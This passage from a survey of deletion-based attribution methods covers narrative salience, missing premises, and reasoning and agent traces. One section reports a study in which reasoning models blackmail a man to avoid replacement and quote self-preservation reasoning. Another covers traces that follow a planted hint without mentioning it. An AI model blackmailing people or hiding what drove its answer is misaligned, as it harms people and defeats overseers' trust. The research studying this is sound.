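| The same, trained to judge answerability first | 72.9% | 72.4% |

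Without help, both models detected the gap in about half the cases but still answered in most of those. A simple instruction tripled the rate at which Qwen declined to answer, so much of the failure seems to be a tendency to answer rather than an inability to detect the gap. The special training reduced correct answers on complete problems from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

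Ordinary training may teach models to invent missing premises silently. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 274 mathematical, logical and everyday problems with a premise missing. They distinguished five responses: inventing the premise silently, stating an assumption, declining to answer, answering in terms of the unknown quantity, and asking for the premise. They scored asking highest and silent invention lowest. Further training that rewarded only correct answers to complete problems lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 22.8 to 8.7, while its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 83.7% to 93.9%. Training that also included missing-premise problems raised the score to 51.7.

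Tong and colleagues had people verify all 274 problems. Their automatic filter for judging whether a problem had become unanswerable agreed with experts on 93.0% of a separate sample. Outside synthetic logic, then, judgments about whether a premise was necessary can be wrong, and some apparent failures to notice a gap may be correct answers to problems that were still solvable. Ordinary arguments also leave obvious premises unstated. Clark and colleagues would like a model to infer "My house has a roof" from "Buildings have roofs" without being told that houses are buildings.

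Tests on newer models mostly involve gaps other than missing premises. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models pairs of tasks to carry out with software tools, where the model should act in one version and hold back in the other. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 59.5% and 59.4% on the pairs. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct answers from sets of options. Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an answer for between 17% and 54% of the questions with no correct option, depending on the subject, and the Qwen models did so for at least 90%. These results suggest that models still often answer when they shouldn't, but removing an answer option is different from removing a premise.

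*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) shows why such rates should be compared with the rates on the complete questions. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised the rate at which eight recent models declined to answer by an average of only 5 percentage points. ChatGPT Astra had the largest increase, 11.1 points, but it declined 63.0% of the questions even when the correct option was present. Without the 63.0% figure, its rate of about 74% after the replacement would look like good detection of the missing answer.

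## Removing events from a story

Stories, unlike logic puzzles, have no proof that shows the analyst which sentences are needed to reach the conclusion. But literary theorists had a deletion test for stories long before language models existed.

### Barthes's test

The French critic Roland Barthes proposed the test in a 1966 essay on the structure of narratives, later translated in *Image – Music – Text*. Barthes distinguishes two kinds of event, cardinal functions and catalysers. A cardinal function opens, continues or closes an alternative that affects what comes next. When a telephone rings, for example, James Bond can answer it or not, and his choice changes the story. A catalyser only fills the space between such moments, as when Bond walks to the desk or puts down his cigarette. A writer can cut the cigarette without changing what happens, but cutting the ringing would leave Bond with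 no reason to answer the telephone.

Barthes writes that deleting a cardinal function alters the story, while deleting a catalyser alters the discourse, the way the story is told. He defines a cardinal function by its links to other functions, not by its importance, and even a trivial telephone call contains several cardinal functions. Later work often uses the stronger claim in Gerald Prince's dictionary of narratology that removing a cardinal function destroys the story's causal and chronological coherence.

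Both points matter when a language model runs the test. The model assigns probabilities to wording, so cutting the cigarette from the story can change those probabilities too. A large effect from a deletion is evidence that later text depends on the event, but readers may not find the event important.

### Turning the test into a score

Otake, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Event Salience in Narratives via Barthes' Cardinal Functions*, made the test a computation. They delete the sentence that contains an event and measure how much less probable the rest of the story becomes:

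salience(k) = (1/T) × [log p(later sentences | story up to and including k) − log p(later sentences | story up to k, without k)]

T is the number of tokens after sentence k. This is the ordinary removal score averaged over tokens, with the rest of the story as the target output. But the model didn't write that target, which gets shorter as k moves towards the end.

They illustrate the score with a six-sentence *Cinderella*, using GPT-2 without further training.

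| Sentence | Key event? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cinderella draws water from a well | No | 0.193 |
| 2. A fairy godmother brings clothes, a carriage and a coachman | Yes | 0.309 |
| 3. Cinderella goes to the ball | Yes | 0.214 |
| 4. She greets her stepsisters, who do not notice | No | −0.014 |
| 5. The prince falls in love with her | Yes | 0.394 |
| 6. She marries the prince | Yes | −0.112 |

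The prince and the godmother score highest, as they should. The marriage scores lowest because nothing follows it. Otake and colleagues score a final sentence by its effect on a single end-of-text marker, and they acknowledge that this makes its score erratic. Removing the noise would not solve the problem, because the test measures how much later events depend on an event, and no events follow the last one.

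The shrinking target also affects the order of the other sentences. Summing and averaging give the same ranking when every removal has the same target, but here the rankings differ. Counting one token per word, removing the godmother lowers the log-probability of the 28 later words by an average of 0.309 each, or about 8.7 in total. Removing the prince's love lowers that of the last four words by an average of 0.394 each, or about 1.6 in total. The prince's love therefore ranks first by average, but the godmother ranks first by sum.

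The well's effect is harder to explain. Otake and colleagues also list the effect of each deletion on each later sentence, and deleting the well lowered the average log-probability of the ball sentence by 0.807, nearly as much as deleting the godmother did (0.876). Weighted by length, the well's effects on the five later sentences average about 0.35. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.193 in the ranking and would move the well to second place. Fetching water has little to do with going to a ball, but the first sentence also introduces Cinderella by name. GPT-2 has presumably seen her story many times, so deleting the sentence removes a strong clue about which story this is. Mara's first sentence had the same problem.

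### Results on folktales

The real test used 15 Russian folktales with 1,302 sentences. Annotators had marked 170 events that perform one of the standard plot roles identified by the folklorist Vladimir Propp, whose work Barthes built on. Otake and colleagues ranked the sentences of each tale and computed mean average precision, counting sentences that contain marked events as correct.

| Method | Mean average precision |
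|---|---|
| Random order | 0.213 |
| Earlier sentences higher | 0.185 |
| Later sentences higher | 0.277 |
| Distinctive words (TF-IDF) | 0.279 |
| Deletion, GPT-2 as released | 0.261 |
| Deletion, GPT-2 trained further on novels | 0.265 |
| Deletion, GPT-2 trained further on the folktales | 0.280 |
| Deletion (novels) plus distinctive words | 0.301 |

TF-IDF scores a sentence by adding up the weights of its words, with more weight for words that are rare in other texts. Although it doesn't take plot into account, deletion beat it by only 0.001, and only after GPT-2 had trained on the text of the test stories. Without that training, deletion did worse than assuming that later sentences matter more. The combined score of 0.301 was not significantly better than that of TF-IDF alone (p = 0.21). Deletion clearly beats chance on these tales, but the evidence for the paper's broader claim that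 it beats the baselines is much weaker.

Otake and colleagues also tried to remove events more precisely. One method replaced every verb in the sentence with a form of "do", and another also replaced the people and things involved with "someone" and "something". Neither did better overall than deleting the whole sentence. The researchers suspect the resulting sentences were too unnatural for GPT-2, which is the usual objection to masking.

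In a preliminary check on about 98,000 five-sentence stories from the ROCStories collection, deleting a sentence made the rest of the story less probable in 94% of cases. But the check counted every sentence as important, so there were no unimportant ones for comparison. Deleting a trivial sentence may have the same effect, as the example of the well shows.

### From folktales to novels

Leave-one-out takes too much computation for whole books, so *Memory and Knowledge Augmented Language Models for Inferring Salience in Long-Form Stories* (Wilmot and Keller, 2021) measures the effect of a deletion only on the next 128 word pieces, about a paragraph.

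Before predicting the next passage, the model also retrieves earlier passages of the same book and entries from a collection of plot summaries. When it reached the last meeting of Pip and Estella in *Great Expectations*, it drew most on the passage describing their early meeting in the garden, about 100,000 words earlier.

Annotating whole novels by hand would have cost too much, so Wilmot and Keller used study guides. They matched each sentence of a guide's chapter summary to at most three similar sentences in about the same part of the chapter, and counted those as important. This gave labels for 6,939 chapters of 226 works. An average chapter had 148 sentences, 31 of them labelled important.

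| Method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.178 |
| Later sentences higher | 0.152 |
| Earlier sentences higher | 0.207 |
| Sentences typical of the chapter | 0.230 |
| Deletion, without retrieval | 0.246 |
| Swapping instead of deleting | 0.256 |
| Deletion, with retrieval | 0.294 |
| Deletion, measured by change in embedding | 0.312 |

Deletion has a clearer lead on this much larger collection than on the folktales. Retrieval accounts for much of that lead. On the folktales, the new model raised the score for deletion from 0.280 to 0.319. The last row replaces the change in log-probability with the distance between the model's embeddings of the text before and after the deletion.

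Later sentences were more likely to be important in the folktales, and earlier sentences were more likely to be important in the chapters. An analyst who finds that a deletion ranking agrees with readers' judgments should therefore check whether a ranking by position agrees just as well on the same texts.

A score of 0.3 is still low, and some of the errors come from the labels. If two sentences describe the same event, the matching may pick one while the deletion score picks the other. Other errors come from the short window. The convict Magwitch appears in the first two chapters of *Great Expectations* and explicitly returns only in Chapter 40, so a score that covers 128 word pieces can't count his return towards the importance of his first appearance. Wilmot and Keller also note that the score can rank a false lead highly, because a false lead matters for a page or two. Study guides leave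 false leads out because their writers have read to the end.

### What readers choose

Propp's plot roles and study guides are only indirect evidence of what readers find important. In *Contrastive Learning with Narrative Twins for Modeling Story Salience*, Sterner, Lascarides and Keller (2026) asked readers directly, having crowd-workers choose the most important sentence in each of 500 stories from ROCStories. Five people judged each story, and its sentences were ranked by number of votes. Readers often disagreed. The votes were spread about as widely as if each story had two equally good candidates, and when a second group of five judged 50 of the stories, the two groups' rankings correlated at only 0.50.

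Sterner and colleagues compared deletion with three other operations, each drawn from a theory of narrative. All four use embeddings instead of the probability of later text:

- Deletion: 1 − similarity(whole story, story without the sentence)
- Shifting: 1 − average similarity(whole story, story with the sentence moved to each other position)
- Disruption: 1 − similarity(story up to and including the sentence, story up to just before it)
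- Summarization: similarity(whole story, the sentence alone)

Summarization also comes from Barthes, who held that a story's cardinal functions are its best summary. Deletion and summarization are closely related to the tests for necessity and sufficiency.

The embeddings came from versions of BERT with different training. One had further training in filling in masked words. The others had contrastive training, which teaches a model to give similar embeddings to two versions of a story and different embeddings to stories with different plots. One of these was trained on "narrative twins", which tell the same plot in different words. Another was trained on "dropout twins", which are the same text processed twice with different random parts of the network switched off. The table gives the rank correlation with readers.

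| Operation | Masked words | Dropout twins | Narrative twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Shifting | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Disruption | −0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Summarization | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Ranking sentences only by position, with later ones higher, scored 0.29, so deletion with ordinary masked-word training predicted readers' choices less well than position did. With contrastive training, deletion beat that baseline, but summarization did better still and came fairly close to the agreement between readers. GPT-4.1 reached 0.52 when asked to give each sentence an importance score. If the only goal is to predict which sentence readers will choose, asking a large model works better than deletion.

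The improvement from 0.20 to 0.38 depended on the distractors used in training. For each of 20,000 training stories, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a distractor, a similar story with a different main event, and the model learned to tell the two apart. Without these distractors, the correlation for deletion with narrative twins fell from 0.38 to 0.03. To write a distractor, GPT-4.1 mini had to decide which event was the main one, so the training passed on its judgment of what matters. Sterner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak form of supervision. Because the 0.38 comes from a model trained to notice main events, there's little reason to expect a similar correlation from deletion scores on a model trained for something else.

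### The tennis story

One of the paper's own examples shows how far the operations can differ on a single story.

| Sentence | Deletion | Shifting | Disruption | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricky was playing tennis with Bob. | 0.018 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.351 |
| Bob served the ball and hit Ricky right in the head! | 0.161 | 0.088 | 0.610 | 0.593 |
| Ricky fainted on the tennis court. | 0.204 | 0.052 | 0.256 | 0.758 |
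| Bob gave Ricky some water to drink. | 0.053 | 0.031 | 0.073 | 0.390 |
| Ricky felt better after resting for awhile. | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.451 |

Sterner and colleagues call the blow to the head the peak of the story, and argue that deleting it would leave a reader confused about why the later events occurred. But their deletion score is highest for the fainting. The fainting also scores highest under summarization, while the blow scores highest under shifting and disruption, the two operations that did worst overall.

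The argument about confusion concerns causes. Removing the blow leaves Ricky's fainting unexplained. The story still makes sense without the fainting, because someone hit in the head by a tennis ball might well want water and a rest. The embedding score measures how far the representation of the whole story moves, so it doesn't test this directly. A model can represent a story about fainting very differently from one without it, even if both are coherent. Otake and colleagues' formula is closer to the causal argument because it measures how well the remaining text predicts what comes next.

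The embedding score does have the advantage that it can assess a final sentence, because it compares whole stories and doesn't need any text after the deletion.

### Longer plots

Sterner and colleagues repeated the comparison on 99 Wikipedia plot summaries of films, which average about 34 sentences and have five turning points each, marked by annotators. The team split each summary into five equal windows and left out the 29% of windows that didn't contain the expected turning point. In the rest, they measured how often the turning point outranked the other sentences in its window. Guessing would score 0.50.

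Deletion scored 0.60 with narrative twins and 0.56 with masked-word training, the same as ranking later sentences higher. Shifting also scored 0.60, and disruption scored 0.54. Summarization was again the best operation, at 0.65. GPT-5 scored 0.76 when asked directly.

Among the kinds of event, deletion did best on the climax (0.66) and was barely above guessing on the major setback (0.54). The summary of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* shows a typical near miss. The first turning point is the journalist Blomkvist agreeing to investigate a disappearance. Among the first seven sentences, deletion ranks it second, behind the opening sentence, which introduces Blomkvist and the libel case he has just lost. Like the first sentence of *Cinderella*, that opening introduces the main character, and removing it may matter for that reason alone.

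### Three questions about the same sentence

The event that matters most in a story can mean at least three things: the event readers consider important, the event the rest of the text depends on, or the sentence that caused a model to make a particular prediction.

Sterner and colleagues' votes show which events matter to readers, and Wilmot and Keller's study guides show this approximately. Both studies use deletion to estimate which events matter, and the correlations show how good the estimates are. Otake and colleagues use GPT-2 to score how much the text depends on each sentence, but they evaluate the scores against plot roles that annotators marked. The text may still depend on a high-scoring sentence that no annotator marked.

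None of these experiments explains a prediction, because none holds fixed an answer that a model gave. Agreement with readers is evidence that the scores are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model. In the tennis story, if the question is "Who gave Ricky water?" and the model answers "Bob", the fourth sentence should have the highest removal score, even though few readers would call it the point of the story. If the question is where Ricky fainted, the third sentence should have the highest score.

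The same formula can measure an event's effect on the rest of the story or on the model's prediction, depending on the target. An analyst who uses the rest of the story as the target will learn little about why the model answered "Bob". Details that Barthes considers minor can also become decisive when the target is a prediction. He gives a character's exact age as an example of information that contributes little to the plot, but a model asked whether that character can vote may need only the age.

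### Endings that give themselves away

A model can also predict how a story ends without using any of its events. The best-known case is the story cloze task, a test of common sense from 2016. A system reads the first four sentences of a story and has to choose the right ending from two options. One story is about John, who acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work. In the right ending, she finds this charming and gives him a second chance. The wrong ending is "John was happy about being rejected."

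In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a simple classifier using only the endings. Its features were the length of the ending, short sequences of words (with most content words replaced by their part of speech), and four-character sequences. It chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best system at the time and far above the 50% expected from guessing. A system by Cai and colleagues (2017) scored 72.5%, also from the endings alone.

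People wrote differently depending on whether they had been asked for a right or a wrong ending. The same person wrote both endings of each pair, so differences between writers can't explain the result. Right endings were slightly longer on average (8.75 words against 8.47) and used more pronouns, while wrong ones used more negative words such as "hates". The task's creators had tried nine simple baselines and found them all close to chance, so the flaw was easy to miss.

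For the classifier that sees only endings, every sentence of the story has a removal score of zero. For a system that reads both the story and the endings, leave-one-out might give small scores to all four story sentences, and someone could easily take the sentence with the largest score as the reason for the choice. The whole-context check guards against this. It is needed even when accuracy is high, because a system could get nearly three-quarters of these questions right without reading the story.

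Schwartz and colleagues used nearly the same comparison to improve a language model. Choosing the ending with the higher probability given the story was right only 55% of the time. They then divided by the probability of the ending without the story:

p(ending | story) / p(ending)

The logarithm of this ratio is the removal score of the entire story. Choosing the ending with the larger ratio raised accuracy to 67.7%, because the ratio corrects for endings that are probable whatever comes before them. Adding the two probabilities and their ratio to the style features raised accuracy to 75.2%, so the story contained useful information that the endings lacked.

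These systems are old, and the experiment shows that the data contained a shortcut, not that every model used it. But because the shortcut is in the test itself, a newer model that scores well on the same questions could be using it too.

### Who knows what

False-belief stories test whether a model keeps track of what a character knows. They suit removal experiments well, because the analyst can work out how each deletion should change the answer. Here is an invented one:

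1. Nina and Omar are in the kitchen.
2. Nina puts her sandwich in the fridge.
3. Nina leaves for work.
4. Omar moves the sandwich to the cupboard.

The question is where Nina will look for her sandwich, and the right answer is the fridge.

| Sentence removed | Right answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. In the kitchen | Fridge |
| 2. Sandwich in the fridge | Cannot tell |
| 3. Nina leaves | Cupboard, since she presumably saw the move |
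| 4. Omar moves the sandwich | Fridge |

A model that tracks Nina's knowledge should depend on sentences 2 and 3. If it still predicts "fridge" when sentence 3 is removed, it may have learned that the first location is usually right in such stories. Suppose removing sentence 4 raises the probability of "fridge" from 0.70 to 0.95. The removal score for sentence 4 is then log 0.70 − log 0.95 = −0.31, which shows that the real location was making the model less likely to predict the right answer.

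*PICTURE* (2026) reports that language models tend to answer questions about a character's false belief according to where things really are. Several earlier prompting methods have the model first delete the events a character doesn't know about, then answer from the shortened story, but the model sometimes deletes the wrong event. *PICTURE* instead makes the character's lack of knowledge explicit, and improved results on false-belief tasks by 7.3% over existing prompting methods that use no examples. The earlier methods delete events to help the model answer, not to measure which events the answer depended on. To measure that, an analyst would still have to remove sentences from the story and compare the results.

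Some useful tests need an edit rather than a deletion. In a standard false-belief story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes how Ullman changed such stories in 2023. In one version the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5 often passed the original stories and failed the altered ones. Deleting the label would also remove the reason for the false belief, but no deletion can make the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its failures are weak evidence about current models, but the same method can be used to test them.

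### Symptoms in a medical history

A patient's description of an illness is also a kind of story, and the diagnosis is its natural target output. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) removes one clause at a time from four short descriptions. The results for the description of psoriasis, a skin disease, were as follows.

| Clause removed | Probability of psoriasis afterwards |
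|---|---|
| Dry silvery scales peeling off | 0.12% |
| Skin is cracked | 100.00% |
| Itchy red rash | 100.00% |
| Bleeds occasionally | 100.00% |

With the full description, the probability was also 100.00%. Removing the mention of scales changed the diagnosis to impetigo, a skin infection, with a probability of 99.59%. In a description of arthritis, removing one clause also changed the diagnosis. In the other two descriptions, which listed several typical symptoms, no single removal changed the probability by more than 0.02 points.

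The psoriasis result clearly explains a particular prediction, and it agrees with the medical view that silvery scales are the characteristic sign. But the paper's author wrote all four descriptions and decided which clauses were characteristic, so they can't show how often the classifier relies on the right symptom in real patients' accounts. The classifier also seems overconfident once the main clue is gone, because it is nearly certain of impetigo even though a cracked, itchy rash that sometimes bleeds has many possible causes.

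The zeros are harder to interpret. The paper plausibly attributes those in the last two descriptions to redundancy among the symptoms, which could be tested by removing several clauses together. Rounding may also hide small effects, since a fall from 99.9999% to 99.996% would still appear as 100.00%.

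## Removing steps from a model's own reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each sentence of this reasoning trace is input for everything the model writes after it, so an analyst can remove one and see what happens to the answer. But the model wrote these segments itself, and this changes what a removal measures. Here is a short invented trace about five boxes of 12 eggs, where ten of the eggs broke:

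1. Five boxes of 12 make 60 eggs.
2. Ten broke, so 60 − 10 = 50 are left.
3. Check: 50 + 10 = 60, so that is right.

The target output is "50". If the analyst deletes only sentence 1, sentence 2 still contains both the 60 and the answer. Deleting only sentence 2 leaves the 50 in sentence 3. Every sentence therefore has a removal score near zero, although together they contain the whole calculation.

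The analyst could instead delete sentence 1 and everything after it, then let the model continue from there. The model will almost certainly multiply 5 by 12 again, which restores the missing step and leaves the answer unchanged.

Removing a sentence while keeping the later text fixed tests whether the model needs that sentence to get the answer from finished reasoning. If the model rewrites the later text after the removal, the test instead measures whether the sentence affected the reasoning that came after it.

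### Resampling from a sentence onward

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, chose to let the model rewrite the later text. To score sentence i, they did the following:

1. Cut the trace just before sentence i and have the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation, called a rollout, begins with a replacement for sentence i.
2. Cut the trace just after sentence i and collect another 100 rollouts.
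3. From the rollouts without sentence i, discard those whose replacement means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups using KL divergence.

importance(i) = KL[answers when a different sentence replaces i ‖ answers when i is kept]

Suppose the answer is 19 in 80% of the rollouts that keep a sentence and in 40% of those with a different sentence in its place, and 20 in all the others. The sentence's importance is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2) = 0.38. If the sentence had instead lowered the share of 19s from 80% to 40%, its importance would still be positive, at 0.33. The score measures how much a sentence mattered but not which answer it made more likely, so the analyst needs to look at the answers too.

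Bogdan and colleagues use a small embedding model to determine whether two sentences differ in meaning. They set the cutoff at the median similarity between original and replacement sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different, though some of those may only be rewordings.

They tested the method on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using ten competition mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They chose such problems because resampling can't detect anything if the answer never varies. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, giving 20 traces with an average of 144 sentences. They used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight categories by function.

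Planning sentences ("I'll solve this by applying the area formula") and uncertainty management ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier") had higher average importance than calculations and recalled facts. Calculations were the most common category, at 33% of sentences. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the same ten problems.

An older test ranks the sentences differently. It interrupts the model before and after each sentence, makes it answer immediately, and compares the answers. Calculations score highest because they bring the trace closer to a stated result. The test misses sentences that only start a useful line of work.

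One trace shows how rollouts differ from forcing an immediate answer. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by giving each of the five digits four binary digits, for a total of 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary, so the right answer is 19. Accuracy across the rollouts fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this turning point, because sentence 13 contains no result yet.

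The low scores for calculations need careful interpretation. The model tends to write much the same calculation again from the same preceding text, so fewer of the replacements differ from the original and the scores are based on fewer rollouts. An answer share of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 rollouts and 16 points with ten. An essential calculation can also score low because the model reliably does it a sentence or two later when its sentence is replaced.

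Bogdan and colleagues compared their results with those of a second experiment, in which they blocked attention to one sentence and measured the change in each later one. The two experiments' estimates of how much each sentence affects later ones had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. They consider this substantial, given that blocking attention measures only direct effects. The correlation is still too weak for one method to replace the other.

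### Steps that come back

Step 3 of the method checks only the sentence that directly replaces the original, so the same idea can return later in the rollout. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling whenever the content reappeared. They call the number of interventions needed before it stays away the sentence's resilience. They then computed importance using only rollouts where the content never returned:

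importance++(i) = KL[answers when nothing similar to i appears from position i onward ‖ answers when i is kept]

They applied this to a scenario where models sometimes blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and collected 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

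Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove. It took about one to four interventions to keep them from reappearing, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences scored higher. The original importance score was fairly uniform across categories, so this difference appeared only when the content was kept out of the whole trace.

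The measure itself may partly cause the result for planning. If a sentence proposes sending the threatening email, few of the rollouts that never mention anything similar will end in blackmail. Selecting those rollouts would produce a large effect even if the sentence itself had little influence.

The result for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, because a model can blackmail someone without stating a motive. Macar and colleagues conclude that statements about self-preservation are more like rationalizations than causes, and suggest that self-preservation may not drive the behaviour. The experiment supports the claim about the statements better than the claim about the motive, because the prompt still describes the threat to the model, which could influence its choice without appearing in the reasoning.

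They also tested whether handwritten edits are a good substitute for resampling. They inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or ethical concern into traces about blackmail and whistleblowing. Sentences they wrote or took from other traces mostly changed the outcome very little. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

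The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail traces, the inserted sentence changed the plan within the next few words 67% of the time when it was resampled, compared with 62% to 65% when it wasn't. A resampled sentence may also contain more than the intended doubt, such as an alternative plan. Even so, a near-zero effect from a handwritten replacement is weak evidence that a step doesn't matter, because the model may have ignored text that didn't fit.

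### How many steps are individually critical

Leave-one-out deletes one step and keeps the later steps in place. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied it to correct traces from four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, the school-level GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. They split the traces at paragraph breaks and before words such as "So", "Wait" and "However", and merged fragments of fewer than 12 words into the previous step. A step counts as critical if deleting it changes the answer.

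| Model | Critical steps, MATH-500 | Critical steps, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.2% | 8.9% |

Zhai and colleagues deleted 11,549 steps, of which only 205 were critical. For three of the models, harder problems had a smaller share of critical steps. They attribute this to longer traces, where each step contributes less.

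Another of their experiments suggests a simpler reason for the low numbers. They kept only the end of a trace and checked whether it was enough to recover the answer. For QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the steps was enough in all 120 traces tested, and for DeepSeek-R1 it was enough in at least 96%. Deleting one earlier step can hardly change an answer that the closing steps already state, so the leave-one-out figures mostly show that the answer could still be read from those steps.

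Cutting steps from the end of the trace avoids this problem. Zhai and colleagues gave each model the first k steps of its own trace, forced it to answer, and recorded the smallest k that produced the correct answer. The remaining steps made up 61% to 93% of the trace on average. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step was enough for at least half of the traces. One 86-step trace about the domain of a logarithm needed only its first step, while a 45-step trace on converting between number bases needed every step.

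These percentages probably overstate how much of the reasoning is unnecessary. The search stops at the first correct answer, even if the model would have answered wrongly after the next step, so a long trace gives the model many chances to be right by luck. The definition also starts at one step instead of none. If a model can solve a problem without written reasoning, the first step wasn't needed, and only the whole-context check would show this.

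When GPT-4o mini read the same partial traces, the share of unneeded steps fell to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3 on MATH-500, it fell from 91% to 31%. Much of the models' apparent benefit from a short opening of a trace must therefore have come from their own ability to solve the problem or interpret their own reasoning.

### Minimal sets of steps

Deleting steps one at a time doesn't show how many could go together. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, define a minimal core as the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's original answer, whether or not that answer is correct:

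minimal core = smallest S such that answer(problem, steps in S) = answer(problem, all steps)

Checking every subset of n steps takes 2ⁿ tests, so the search is greedy. It repeatedly deletes the step whose removal does the least harm without changing the answer, and stops when deleting any remaining step would change the answer. There may still be a smaller set that preserves the answer but that the search can't reach by deleting one step at a time.

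The experiments covered three open models and GPT-5 on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. The models were told to write numbered steps, and their traces averaged about ten steps. The search removed 46% of the steps on average and preserved the original answer in 86% of cases. The 86% is puzzling, because a search that accepts only deletions that preserve the answer should preserve it in every case. The answer may have varied between runs, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

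With 40% of the steps removed, greedy deletion kept the original answer in 84% of cases, compared with 57% for random deletion. Ranking the steps once by their leave-one-out scores and removing the lowest kept it in 77%. Recomputing the scores after each deletion, as greedy deletion does, helps because a step can become necessary once its duplicate is gone.

The size of the units changed the figures considerably:

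| Unit | Average number per trace | Share removed | Answer preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 5.1 | 33% | 90% |
| Numbered step | 9.7 | 46% | 88% |
| Sentence | 12.8 | 51% | 86% |

When only one sentence in a paragraph is necessary, paragraph-level deletion has to keep the whole paragraph, while sentence-level deletion can remove the other sentences. A claim that half of a model's reasoning is unnecessary therefore means little unless it states the unit of deletion. The search also removed a larger share of the steps on easy problems (58%) than on hard ones (34%).

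In one of Chowdhury and Manocha's examples, the problem gives a + b = 10 and ab = 21 and asks for a² + b². The fourth of the six reasoning steps gives the answer, 58, and the sixth verifies it with 3² + 7² = 58. A model given either step hardly needs the others, so one would expect a core of one step. The reported core has three, so either the search stopped early or the model wasn't simply copying a stated result.

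### Why steps that aren't critical can still matter

Zhai and colleagues found that they could remove more than nine in ten steps individually, while Chowdhury and Manocha could remove only about half together. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and traces differ, but they illustrate why individually dispensable steps may not be dispensable as a group. In the trace about eggs, no single deletion removes the answer, but deleting sentences 2 and 3 together does. Reasoning traces are especially prone to this redundancy because models restate and check their results.

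Leave-one-out also removes sentences from a trace that is already written. Without the multiplication in sentence 1, the model might not have written the correct subtraction in sentence 2. But once sentence 2 is there, sentence 1 is no longer needed, so it can score near zero even if it was essential to producing the answer.

An influence can also be spread across so many steps that no single step has much effect. Macar and colleagues found this when they added a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 traces in which R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first i sentences of each trace, and had the model finish it 100 times.

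The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as i increased, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, including how often the model reconsidered. Across all traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. An analyst who deleted the sentences one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered, although together they made the hinted answer more likely even after the hint was removed from the prompt.

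Counting only changed answers also misses smaller effects, which Chowdhury and Manocha's log-probability scores can measure. On average, the three highest-scoring steps accounted for 65% of the total positive score. If all steps in a ten-step trace had equal positive scores, any three would account for 30%.

Removing the entire trace, as in the whole-context check, shows whether the model needed its written reasoning for the answer. If it did, the analyst can cut off the trace just before the answer first appears and run leave-one-out on what remains, so that later restatements of the answer don't hide the effect of the earlier steps.

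### Actions by agents

An agent is a model that does a task by taking actions, such as searching files or sending messages, and reading the results. The record of its work, called a trajectory, contains both the model's own text and text from elsewhere. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,351 trajectories for testing methods that find what led to a given action.

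Their segments, called components, can be system instructions, user messages, agent responses, retrieved memories, reasoning steps or actions. A tool call and its result count as one component, so a result is never left in the trajectory without the request that produced it. Every component before the target action is a candidate.

They compared leave-one-out, averaged over the target's tokens, with an incremental score that adds the components in order:

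incremental score(i) = log p(target | components 1 to i) − log p(target | components 1 to i − 1)

The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled main cause first. Chen and colleagues don't report the last column, which is derived from their count of cases where the cause came immediately before the target.

| Target | Trajectories | Incremental | Leave-one-out | Always choosing the last component |
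|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action that serves the user's task | 409 | 0.621 | 0.372 | 0.286 |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 0.341 | 0.541 | 0.356 |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 409 | 0.154 | 0.697 | 0.501 |
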